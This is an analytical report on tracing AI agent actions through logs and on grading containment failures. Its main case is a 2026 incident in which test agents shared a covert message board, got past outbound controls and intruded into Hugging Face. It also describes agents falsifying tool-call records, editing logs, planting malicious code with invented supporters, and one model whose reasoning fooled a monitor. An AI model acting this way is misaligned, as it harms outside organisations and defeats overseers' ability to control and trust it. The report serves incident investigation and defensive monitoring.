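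Letting labels spread by contact could easily reproduce dependency explosion, so Bao and colleagues added restrictions. Each independent prompt starts a new label, which records the label it replaces. A label cannot overwrite a newer one or one from another session. The log keeps the refused transfers, so an investigator can still follow them.

AgentSight collects unlabelled events and later uses resemblance and timing to judge which reply each belongs to. In AgentLoupe, each event already has a numeric label when it enters the log, so a delay of an hour doesn't affect the link. Bao and colleagues call the resulting association "definitive". The label is less of a guess than a half-second window, but it proves only contact, because a process picks up a file's label by opening the file, whether or not it reads the part the agent wrote. In the scheduled-script test, all five exchanges with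 the model shared one label, so the label alone does not identify which tool call was responsible.

AgentLoupe adds up to 8.0% overhead, most of it from passing the labels. With label passing switched off, Bao and colleagues measured at most 3.1%. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They also did not run AgentSight on the two case studies, but inferred from its design that it would miss both links. That inference is convincing enough for the scheduled script, which started outside the agent's process tree and long after any time window had closed.

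Agent-Warden, the recorder that reduces activity to six operations, applies the same idea without reading prompts. In its formal model a process or file is either marked or not, and each event updates the marks by

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where τ lists what is marked and C holds the arrow for the latest event. Anything marked stays marked, and anything at the end of an arrow from a marked item becomes marked. Cui and colleagues tested it with an agent whose script wrote a temporary file and had another program rename it, after which an unrelated monitoring script started a program that read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 120 runs, while Langfuse, a tool that records what the agent's own software reports, lost the trail at the file.

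Agent-Warden is stricter than AgentLoupe about reads, since it passes a mark only when a read succeeds, but looser about process exits. When a marked process exits, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, whether or not the parent used anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues accept the resulting false links to avoid losing short-lived helper processes.

### Where links break

An agent can start a background program that keeps running after the tool call returns. The program's later actions fall outside AgentSight's time window and may share no words with the model's reply, so only the process tree can link them to it. The tree can also be misleading, because when a parent process exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent, often `systemd`, the program that manages system services. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden may then connect the child's exit to `systemd`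 instead of the process that started it. Labels survive the parent's exit, but Agent-Warden's file labels disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its cached data about the file. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart between writing a script and running it would presumably break the link between the two.

Linking agents to processes also fails to distinguish agents that share a process. Wong and Chen ran a group of agents under AutoGen, a multi-agent framework, and recorded three links from agents to processes, all to the framework's own process. The links were correct, but any of the agents could have been responsible for any file that process wrote.

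A database server that several agents use raises the same problem, and AgentLoupe's restrictions may not solve it. If the server already has one session's label and a request arrives from another, the rule against crossing sessions could leave the first label on work done for the second. The log would contain the refused transfer, but someone would have to look for it. A request number that each agent sends and the server writes into its own log would separate the two sessions' work, as long as every program in between passes the number on.

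To link a shell command to a process, ExecWeave searches for up to three seconds after the tool call for processes whose program name or arguments fit the command. If exactly one fits, it records a link and marks it as inferred, not causal. If two fit, it records no link. In Wong and Chen's tests, this rule avoided the errors that come from picking the nearest candidate. But when the recorder had missed the real process and one similar process remained, ExecWeave linked the wrong one, with no indication that a better candidate had existed.

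ExecWeave's portable version checks at intervals which processes are running, so it often misses short ones. With a check every 20 milliseconds, it caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials, and with a check every half second, in none. It also lengthened the test workloads by between 62% and 409%. A recorder that the kernel notifies of every new process avoids these gaps, so the reliability of a link depends partly on the type of recorder, which the link itself does not show.

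When an agent hands work to another machine, local records can link events only as far as the network connection. Wong and Chen note that tracing the work further requires records from whoever operates the other machine. The two sets of records must also share some identifying information, preferably a request number. Matching them by address and time is adequate for a quiet server, but on a busy one it reintroduces the false dependencies that *HADES* describes.

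### What a correct link establishes

When an investigator can connect an event to a tool call, and the tool call to a prompt, the first link is stronger than the second. Ordinary software connects the tool call to the event. The harness runs what the model requested and the kernel carries it out, so a correct link establishes that the tool call led to the event. The link between the prompt and the tool call passes through the model, and the record shows only that the prompt was in the input, along with everything else there, when the model produced the call.

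Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, classify links by their source. The harness or the system records some as they happen, a person or program infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for example by citing a document as its reason. The paper treats declared links as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. It adds that a log can show that one agent sent another a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The links in *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, record which call led to which operation, but not why the model made the call.

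To find out what caused an outcome, an investigator has to change something and rerun the agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this by altering one step of a failed run, letting the agent continue from there, and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. The step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, so tracing a deleted file to the tool call that deleted it may not identify where the agent decided to delete it. Asking a language model to identify the responsible step is not a reliable substitute, since Shah puts the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, at about 14%.

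In AgentSight's hidden-instruction case, the joined trace shows that the agent downloaded the page and then uploaded the account list. Running the agent repeatedly without the hidden text would show whether the text caused the upload.

The rewritten test file is harder to interpret. Even if the edit could be linked perfectly to a particular tool call, and that call to the instruction to make the failing tests pass, the agent might have honestly judged the test to be wrong or might have changed it only to force a pass. The model's chain of thought might favour one explanation, but it is a declared link, and experiments are needed to determine how reliable it is.

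## How containment failures appear in the records

A containment failure happens when an agent's actions take effect beyond the limits its operators intended. The agent that rewrote the test file did not cause one, because it never left its sandbox, and its operators could restore the file. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all disclosed that agents under test had acted without permission on the open internet. A security firm reported a milder case involving a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The published accounts describe agents getting past a working barrier only in the attack on Hugging Face, though news reports often called these cases escapes.

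### Four grades

| Grade | What happened | Records that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempt | The agent tried to cross a limit and the barrier held | A failed system call, or a firewall entry for a blocked connection |
| Open path | The agent used a route that its operators had left open by mistake | An allowed connection, the settings in force at the time, and evidence of what the operators intended |
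| Breached barrier | The agent got past a control that was working | Evidence that the control blocked such requests, and that the agent then disabled or avoided it |
| Outside effect | The agent changed or copied something on a system belonging to someone else | The other party's logs, ideally matched with the agent's |

A refused attempt is not a containment failure, because nothing took effect beyond the limit. It is still worth recording because it shows that the control worked and that the agent tested it. An investigator will need both facts if the agent later gets through.

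"Open path" and "breached barrier" describe how an agent got out, and "outside effect" describes what it did afterwards. An agent might defeat a strong barrier without accessing anyone else's systems, or leave through an open path and copy a stranger's database. The amount of damage therefore doesn't show how good the barrier was, so each case needs separate grades for the route and the effect.

A proxy's log can show that a sandbox connected to an outside address without showing why the connection was allowed. If the log contains an allowed connection to GitHub, a site that hosts code, the operators may have permitted GitHub so that the agent could install software, or they may have forgotten to block it. The agent may also have tampered with the proxy's rules. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the proxy's settings at the moment of the connection and a history of who changed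 them. The current settings aren't enough, because someone may have corrected them after the incident. If the rules allowed the connection and the agent had not altered them, the agent did not break through a barrier. To find out whether the access was a mistake, the investigator can then check the test plan, the contract with the evaluator, or the prompt that told the agent it had no internet access.

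An agent can also break out without its sandbox contacting an outside address. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal server from which agents installed software packages, and that server could reach the internet to fetch them. Once agents could make the server send requests for them, their own traffic went to this approved server, which then made outside connections it had permission to make. To detect the breakout, a monitor would have had to compare the agents' traffic with the server's or read the requests.

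Some cases fit none of the routes in the table. For example, an operator may grant internet access so the agent can download tools, and the agent may use it to bother strangers. No control failed, because the limit was only stated in the instructions or assumed by the operator. A firewall log cannot show when an agent crosses such a limit.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The dates of the alerts and of OpenAI's responses to them come from OpenAI's own technical report. METR's investigation focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July 2026. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

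On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them through the package server, Artifactory, but left a file on the server. On 12 May an agent that was missing a different file wrote a note there, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them, so at first they could use this message board without bypassing any controls. But by 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, which OpenAI's controls should have prevented. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and also observed some disallowed internet access.

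On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The usual filters against hacking were switched off during the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for network services that respond. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

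Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and altered settings, signs that an intruder had controlled the server as an administrator. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI blocked the known routes, reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server also cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant for agents to be communicating.

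By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board, and some were back on the internet. On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, was blocked by OpenAI's outbound controls, and then got around them through Artifactory. This is the clearest evidence of a breached barrier, because the block shows that the controls had been working against that agent. On 10 July, another agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

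The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents first got its servers to disclose internal files, then ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some attempts still failed. One agent took a worker's temporary credentials and used them to request wider listings and stored secrets, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked the requests.

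METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were on the new board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR partly reconstructed the data behind these totals, so they are better treated as rough estimates.

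### Identifying the actor

Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack. Software that uses a language model to sort security signals had flagged the intrusion from a combination of signals. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, work out the attack's timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, apparently built on a harness for security research. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

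Both suggestions were wrong. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and their developer was testing them with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's logs, like most third-party logs, contained little evidence of who was sending the commands. The agents had also passed instructions and results through public services, so tracing a connection would often have led to another company.

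OpenAI had records of the agents but did not yet know what they had done outside. On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests made with Artifactory's access rights. Responders linked them to an ExploitGym run, but nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, this alert would probably not have fired.

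The investigation led to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store stolen credentials and attack files. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Three matches followed:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack.
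- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account.** So did the same account at Organization 1.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials in public and a second intruder could have done the same. The storage account has a similar weakness, because it belonged to an ordinary user whose credential had also leaked. The hostname is stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal package server or to know its name. Coincidence is a poor explanation for all three together. OpenAI is the source for this exchange, but a company has little motive to invent evidence that its own agents attacked somebody. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

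The match identified an organisation's test environment, but OpenAI needed its own transcripts to determine which agent or model had taken each step. Those transcripts could have identified the attacker without help from Hugging Face. In one excerpt OpenAI later published, an agent reasons, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". In another, an agent notes that its first command on a Hugging Face worker ran at 17:24:54, which is precise enough to check against Hugging Face's log. OpenAI had this information from the day of the attack, but the people looking for an intruder had not yet found it.

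### The other disclosures of 2026

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own transcripts and reported the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August, and on the same day OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which outside testers had been using its models. Meta gave its account in a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Frontier Security reported the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it had tested, and Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) quotes that report at length.

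| Case | Extent | Route | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in tests built by Irregular | 4 incidents in 7 runs | Open path | Intrusions into real organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 real systems |
| OpenAI's models, tested by Irregular | One real website | Open path | The agent exploited the site and used credentials it found |
| Meta's model, tested by Irregular | One company | Open path | The agent exploited a weakness in a live service |
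| Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | One benchmark | Open path | None reported |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, tested by AISI | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Access granted for another purpose | Deceptive approaches to real people; malicious code offered to a real project |

Three of the five cases involve Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. In all three, a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents at other labs came from the same testing environment, and eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular linked Meta's case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed. The three cases are closer to one fault that several developers' models encountered than to three independent signs that agents can defeat sandboxes.

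Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents, which involved six runs. In the most serious, four runs attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

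In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The assessment also reports that the agents in the database case deleted records, which the July account does not mention. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs such as public network addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search was far better than the first, but it relied on transcripts and on Anthropic's own model to review the flagged ones. Firewall logs from the test machines would be a more independent check on whether any other run had gone online.

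Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had then exploited a weakness in a third party's service. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, Irregular said the case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Both accounts support the open-path grade. The effect on the third party is less certain. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the third party's internal systems. Without that company's logs, outsiders can't tell how extensive the changes were.

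Kimi K3 did the least. Frontier Security ran it in a sandbox that blocked most websites but allowed some for software maintenance, including GitHub. The model checked its network access, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solution. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox, which it had built with AISI's free testing software. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier and AISI disagree about who left GitHub accessible, but neither says the model broke through a barrier.

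The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as all having escaped. Paganini reports that a website tracking such incidents listed seven each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot and one for Meta. Such a tally counts copying an answer from a public website the same as taking over another company's servers.

In AISI's own case, some agents went beyond the scope of the exercise, but none tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the wider internet. AISI judged 19 actions to be unsanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine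 of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of those actions came from one agent's long effort to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. According to a diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public tested the code, which briefly gave the agent access to that person's sandbox. Under the grades above, this is a small outside effect.

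AISI's 10 runs in 122, about 8%, and Anthropic's original 6 in 141,006, about 0.004%, measure different things. AISI counted runs of two hard exercises with the internet switched on, while Anthropic counted a very large and varied set of tests in which it thought access had been possible. Neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

### When an alert fires but nobody grasps it

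In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security experts are surprised that AI labs lacked the controls to see such behaviour as it happened. That criticism fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's monitoring flagged something unusual on 27 June. People investigated within the day and found the right source, but they did not realise how much it mattered. OpenAI took another 23 days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

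This mistake was easier to make during a hacking test, where a port sweep that would be alarming on an office network may look like an agent doing its job. The alert of 5 July was harder to dismiss, and responders treated it as a compromise. They investigated a damaged server, repaired it and let the tests resume. The people in charge that day did not know that supposedly isolated agents were sharing what they learned, so that closing one route would not stop a group already looking for others. Knowing this would have changed their assessment. One team had seen signs of the sharing in late May, and the responders of 27 June had seen the message board too. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

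AISI's response was much faster. On 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had offered to the public project, which was clearly not part of a simulated exercise. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, and for up to three days nothing the agents did was unusual enough to trigger an alert from the general system.

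Hugging Face's weak point may have been how long its alert took to reach a responder. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend, and one of the company's repairs was meant to ensure that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company does not say how long the original alert waited.

In Anthropic's cases, nobody at the company or at Irregular knew about the internet access until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either. One outside system, PyPI's automatic defences, removed the malicious package after about an hour. This limited the damage but did not lead anyone to the test run behind the package. Anthropic told PyPI where the package had come from only after finding the incident in its own transcripts.

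Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had first reported. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that review an agent's chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning included an argument that the internet it could see was simulated, and the monitor treated that argument as correct. A log of the run's network connections would have contained the real addresses without the argument.

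## Missing, false and misread records

A log of network connections can correct a misled monitor only if the log is complete and genuine and someone reads it correctly. An investigator may mistake a missing record for inactivity. An agent or an intruder may have falsified a record. A human or AI analyst can also misread an accurate one. All three problems arose after the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators measured some of them.

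### How records go missing

Recorders lose events when a machine is busy, because the kernel's buffer has a fixed size. If events arrive faster than the recorder can save them to disk, the buffer fills, and the recorder has to slow the machine down or discard some events. Linux Audit counts the records it loses, and an administrator can set it to halt the machine when this happens. The count is worth checking because the buffer is most likely to overflow during a burst of activity, such as a network scan or the deletion of thousands of files, which may be what the investigator is looking for.

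A reset can also erase part of a record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the attack, describes how OpenAI's containers sometimes returned to an earlier state. A reset wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript and the agent's memory of that period, but not the messages it had posted to the shared board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

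Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed the record of 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, but they think this is too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. They also saw weak evidence that some resets resulted from the agents' own experiments with tampering. If so, some of the gaps are where a record would have been most useful. Other transcripts stop too early. One agent posted a message two hours after its transcript ends.

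The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only an approximate start and end for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. Wijk and colleagues worked out the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example because it ran the `date` command. Between two clock readings, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long:

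t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here k is the entry's position in the transcript, and the readings t₁ and t₂ are at positions k₁ and k₂. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 150. The formula gives 14:04 for entry 120. But if the first step after 14:00 was compiling a program, and that took eight minutes, entry 120 happened at nearly 14:09.

To measure such errors, Wijk and colleagues removed one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. They acknowledge that this test makes the method look better than it is, because clock readings tend to come close together. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were right to within a few minutes.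 The reconstructed times are accurate enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but not to establish which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart, or which copied the other.

The largest gaps came from how OpenAI selected transcripts from its tens of thousands of runs. During the investigators' first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search finds agents that took part in known steps of the attack but can miss those that did something nobody thought to search for.

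In mid-August OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by a simpler rule: every transcript from ExploitGym between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board's storage area and the prefix that agents put on their messages. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The new rule was better because outsiders could tell what it included, but it still left out any agent that communicated only by other routes. Agents had used a different board for about five hours before the main one started, and some passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues find this plausible but did not check it carefully.

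Hugging Face's record was also incomplete. In its first disclosure, the company described its AI agents as analysing the "full attacker action log". Its more cautious later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length, explains that the company retrieved some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had taken over, then matched these with logs from its own platform. It recovered about 17,600 actions this way, but the agents may have taken many more.

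### What a sample of 100 messages can show

Wijk and colleagues tested whether their transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board. An agent, or a program an agent started, must have written every message, so if the transcripts were complete, each message would be traceable to a tool call in one of them.

They first tried this in early August, when they had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and an AI agent searched for the source of each. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the search found the writers of only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for failed searches, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%. The increase from three to six came without any new transcripts,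 so an untraced message may reflect a poor search rather than a missing record.

The test on the final set of 1,300 transcripts went much better. The AI agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact tool call and six more only to the agent that wrote them, and it could not find the source of one. (The report's itemised list has seven messages traced only to an agent, so one of the figures is off by one.) In three cases, an agent being traced had written the message after its transcript ended, and in two, a reset had erased the relevant part of the transcript.

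Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. Coverage clearly rose a great deal, but the 30% and 90% figures are not quite comparable because the first refers to messages about the attack and the second to everything on the board.

Even a perfect score on 100 messages would not have proved that the transcripts were complete. Let p be the true share of messages that can be traced. The chance of tracing all 100 in a random sample is p¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

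p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970.

If the true share p were below 97%, a perfect score of 100 out of 100 would happen less than one time in 20, so a perfect score supports the claim "at least 97%" with 95% confidence. For one failure, solving p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p) = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 95.3%. The same method works for seven failures.

| Result of the test | Best estimate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
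|---|---|---|
| All 100 traced (hypothetical) | 100% | 97.0% |
| 99 traced to an agent | 99% | 95.3% |
| 93 traced to the exact action | 93% | 87.3% |

"Well over 95%" is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the sample alone rules out few values above 95%, and the share of activity in the transcripts could be a few points below 90%. The separate estimate of losses from resets makes the higher figure more believable because it uses a different method and also suggests that only a small part is missing.

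A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but because messages are drawn at random, agents that posted often would still get more weight, and agents that read the board without posting would still be left out. The test measures coverage of messages, which may differ from coverage of agents.

Losing a few percent of the records would hardly change a chart of what most agents were doing, but it could hide a rare event. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, so even 1% is 630 messages. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack or the cheating. They found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did it. Since perhaps a tenth of the activity is missing, this supports the conclusion that agents rarely, if ever, tried to warn a human, but doesn't rule out that some did.

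### False records

The estimate that about 7% of transcripts contain some falsified tool-call entries is probably too low. It comes from an AI classifier that found at least 96 such transcripts but missed others. If the classifier caught three quarters of the cases, for example, the true number would be 128, or about 10%.

The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues saw were all obvious tests. This is only weak evidence that no agent did anything subtler, because a skilful falsification would be harder to notice. Their better argument is that hiding all trace of a falsification takes much more skill than these crude tests did, so if any agent had managed it, the investigators would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts first.

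OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues report altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI shared. If they read the same log, Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing, because it describes a specific command that could not have produced its recorded output.

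Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the cluster where it was running. The transcripts available to Wijk and colleagues show agents trying to edit or delete messages, but none succeeding. Wijk and colleagues think the board was probably not altered in any important way, but they could not rule this out because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. A copy made on 13 July would have been safer evidence of the attack.

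It is also hard to tell from the board alone who wrote a message, because agents chose their own names. On 13 July, 19 agents published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages. The keys let others check that a signed message came from the key's holder. For nearly all the other messages, an investigator needs a transcript to confirm the writer.

### Protecting the record

The first safeguard is to keep the record where the agent can't change it. Some agents in the attack noticed that they could edit log files inside their own containers, and correctly concluded that these were not the copies that mattered. The message board lacked this protection because it was on a server that agents learned to control. An account used to administer a system should not be able to rewrite its logs, since an intruder who takes over the account would then control both the system and the logs. OpenAI now plans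 to put more sensors on host machines, monitor all its research environments to a common standard, and use several independent controls in case one fails.

A recorder should also copy each entry to another machine immediately, so that a later reset or break-in on the first machine can't erase the copy.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones, usually for a fixed period. A hash chain can reveal changes if this protection fails. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

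hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

In a hash chain, altering entry 50 changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outside party should regularly receive and keep the latest hash. The recalculated chain will then not match the saved hash. Entries added since the last deposit can still be altered without detection. Like signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes protect only what is already in the log.

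An investigator needs a second record from a different source to catch false or missing entries. If a program appears only in the kernel's log, the transcript may have lost a tool call. A command that appears only in the transcript may be a falsified entry, or the kernel's recorder may have dropped the event. The recorder's count of lost events helps to distinguish the two.

Comparing two records can give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Suppose a transcript shows 900 file edits, the kernel's log shows 800, and 720 appear in both, which makes 980 different edits in total. The kernel's log contains 720 of the transcript's 900 edits, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all edits, there were 800 / 0.8 = 1,000, so about 20 are missing from both records. The estimate assumes that the two records lose events independently. If a crash cut off both at the same moment, the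 true number missing would be higher.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, describes a further record of the attack, which outside researchers found outside both companies. Agents had used a public link-shortening service to create almost a million links holding pieces of their programs, and the researchers reassembled the pieces into more than 80,000 attack payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and described it as a duplicate of what it already had, but it had not known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months. The discovery provided an independent check on Hugging Face's account and showed that two large investigations had missed a public trail.

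Independent records can differ because they include different kinds of activity. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI's timeline lists the first remote command on the outside sandbox at 08:30 that day. Hugging Face counted submissions to the sandbox's evaluation service as well as shell commands, which may explain the six-hour difference. An investigator would want to confirm this before treating either time as wrong.

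### When AI reads the logs

This case produced far too much material for people to read unaided. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so both Hugging Face and the METR team had AI agents do most of the reading.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

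Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the attack, shows 17,613 actions grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Grouping makes such a log readable, but a person or program has to judge which actions belong together, and a mistake in that judgment carries over into any timeline built on the clusters.

Wijk and colleagues report errors and gaps in their own analysis. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for one kind of automated message returned 351 entries, most of which the investigators expect to be wrong. They also ran 12 searches for particular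 behaviours across the whole dataset, but didn't have time to make much use of the results from several of them.

AI classifiers listed about 110,000 board messages from the transcripts, although the board itself held just over 70,000. Wijk and colleagues think the main reason is that the classifiers counted messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The human investigators also misread "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board. They took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

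The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another analysis agent, using the same model, to review the case. It made the error worse by suggesting that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

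About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating itself. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Using a different model is a sensible precaution for the same reason that two independent records are better than one. Hugging Face did this by luck, since it chose GLM-5.2 before anyone knew which models had attacked it.

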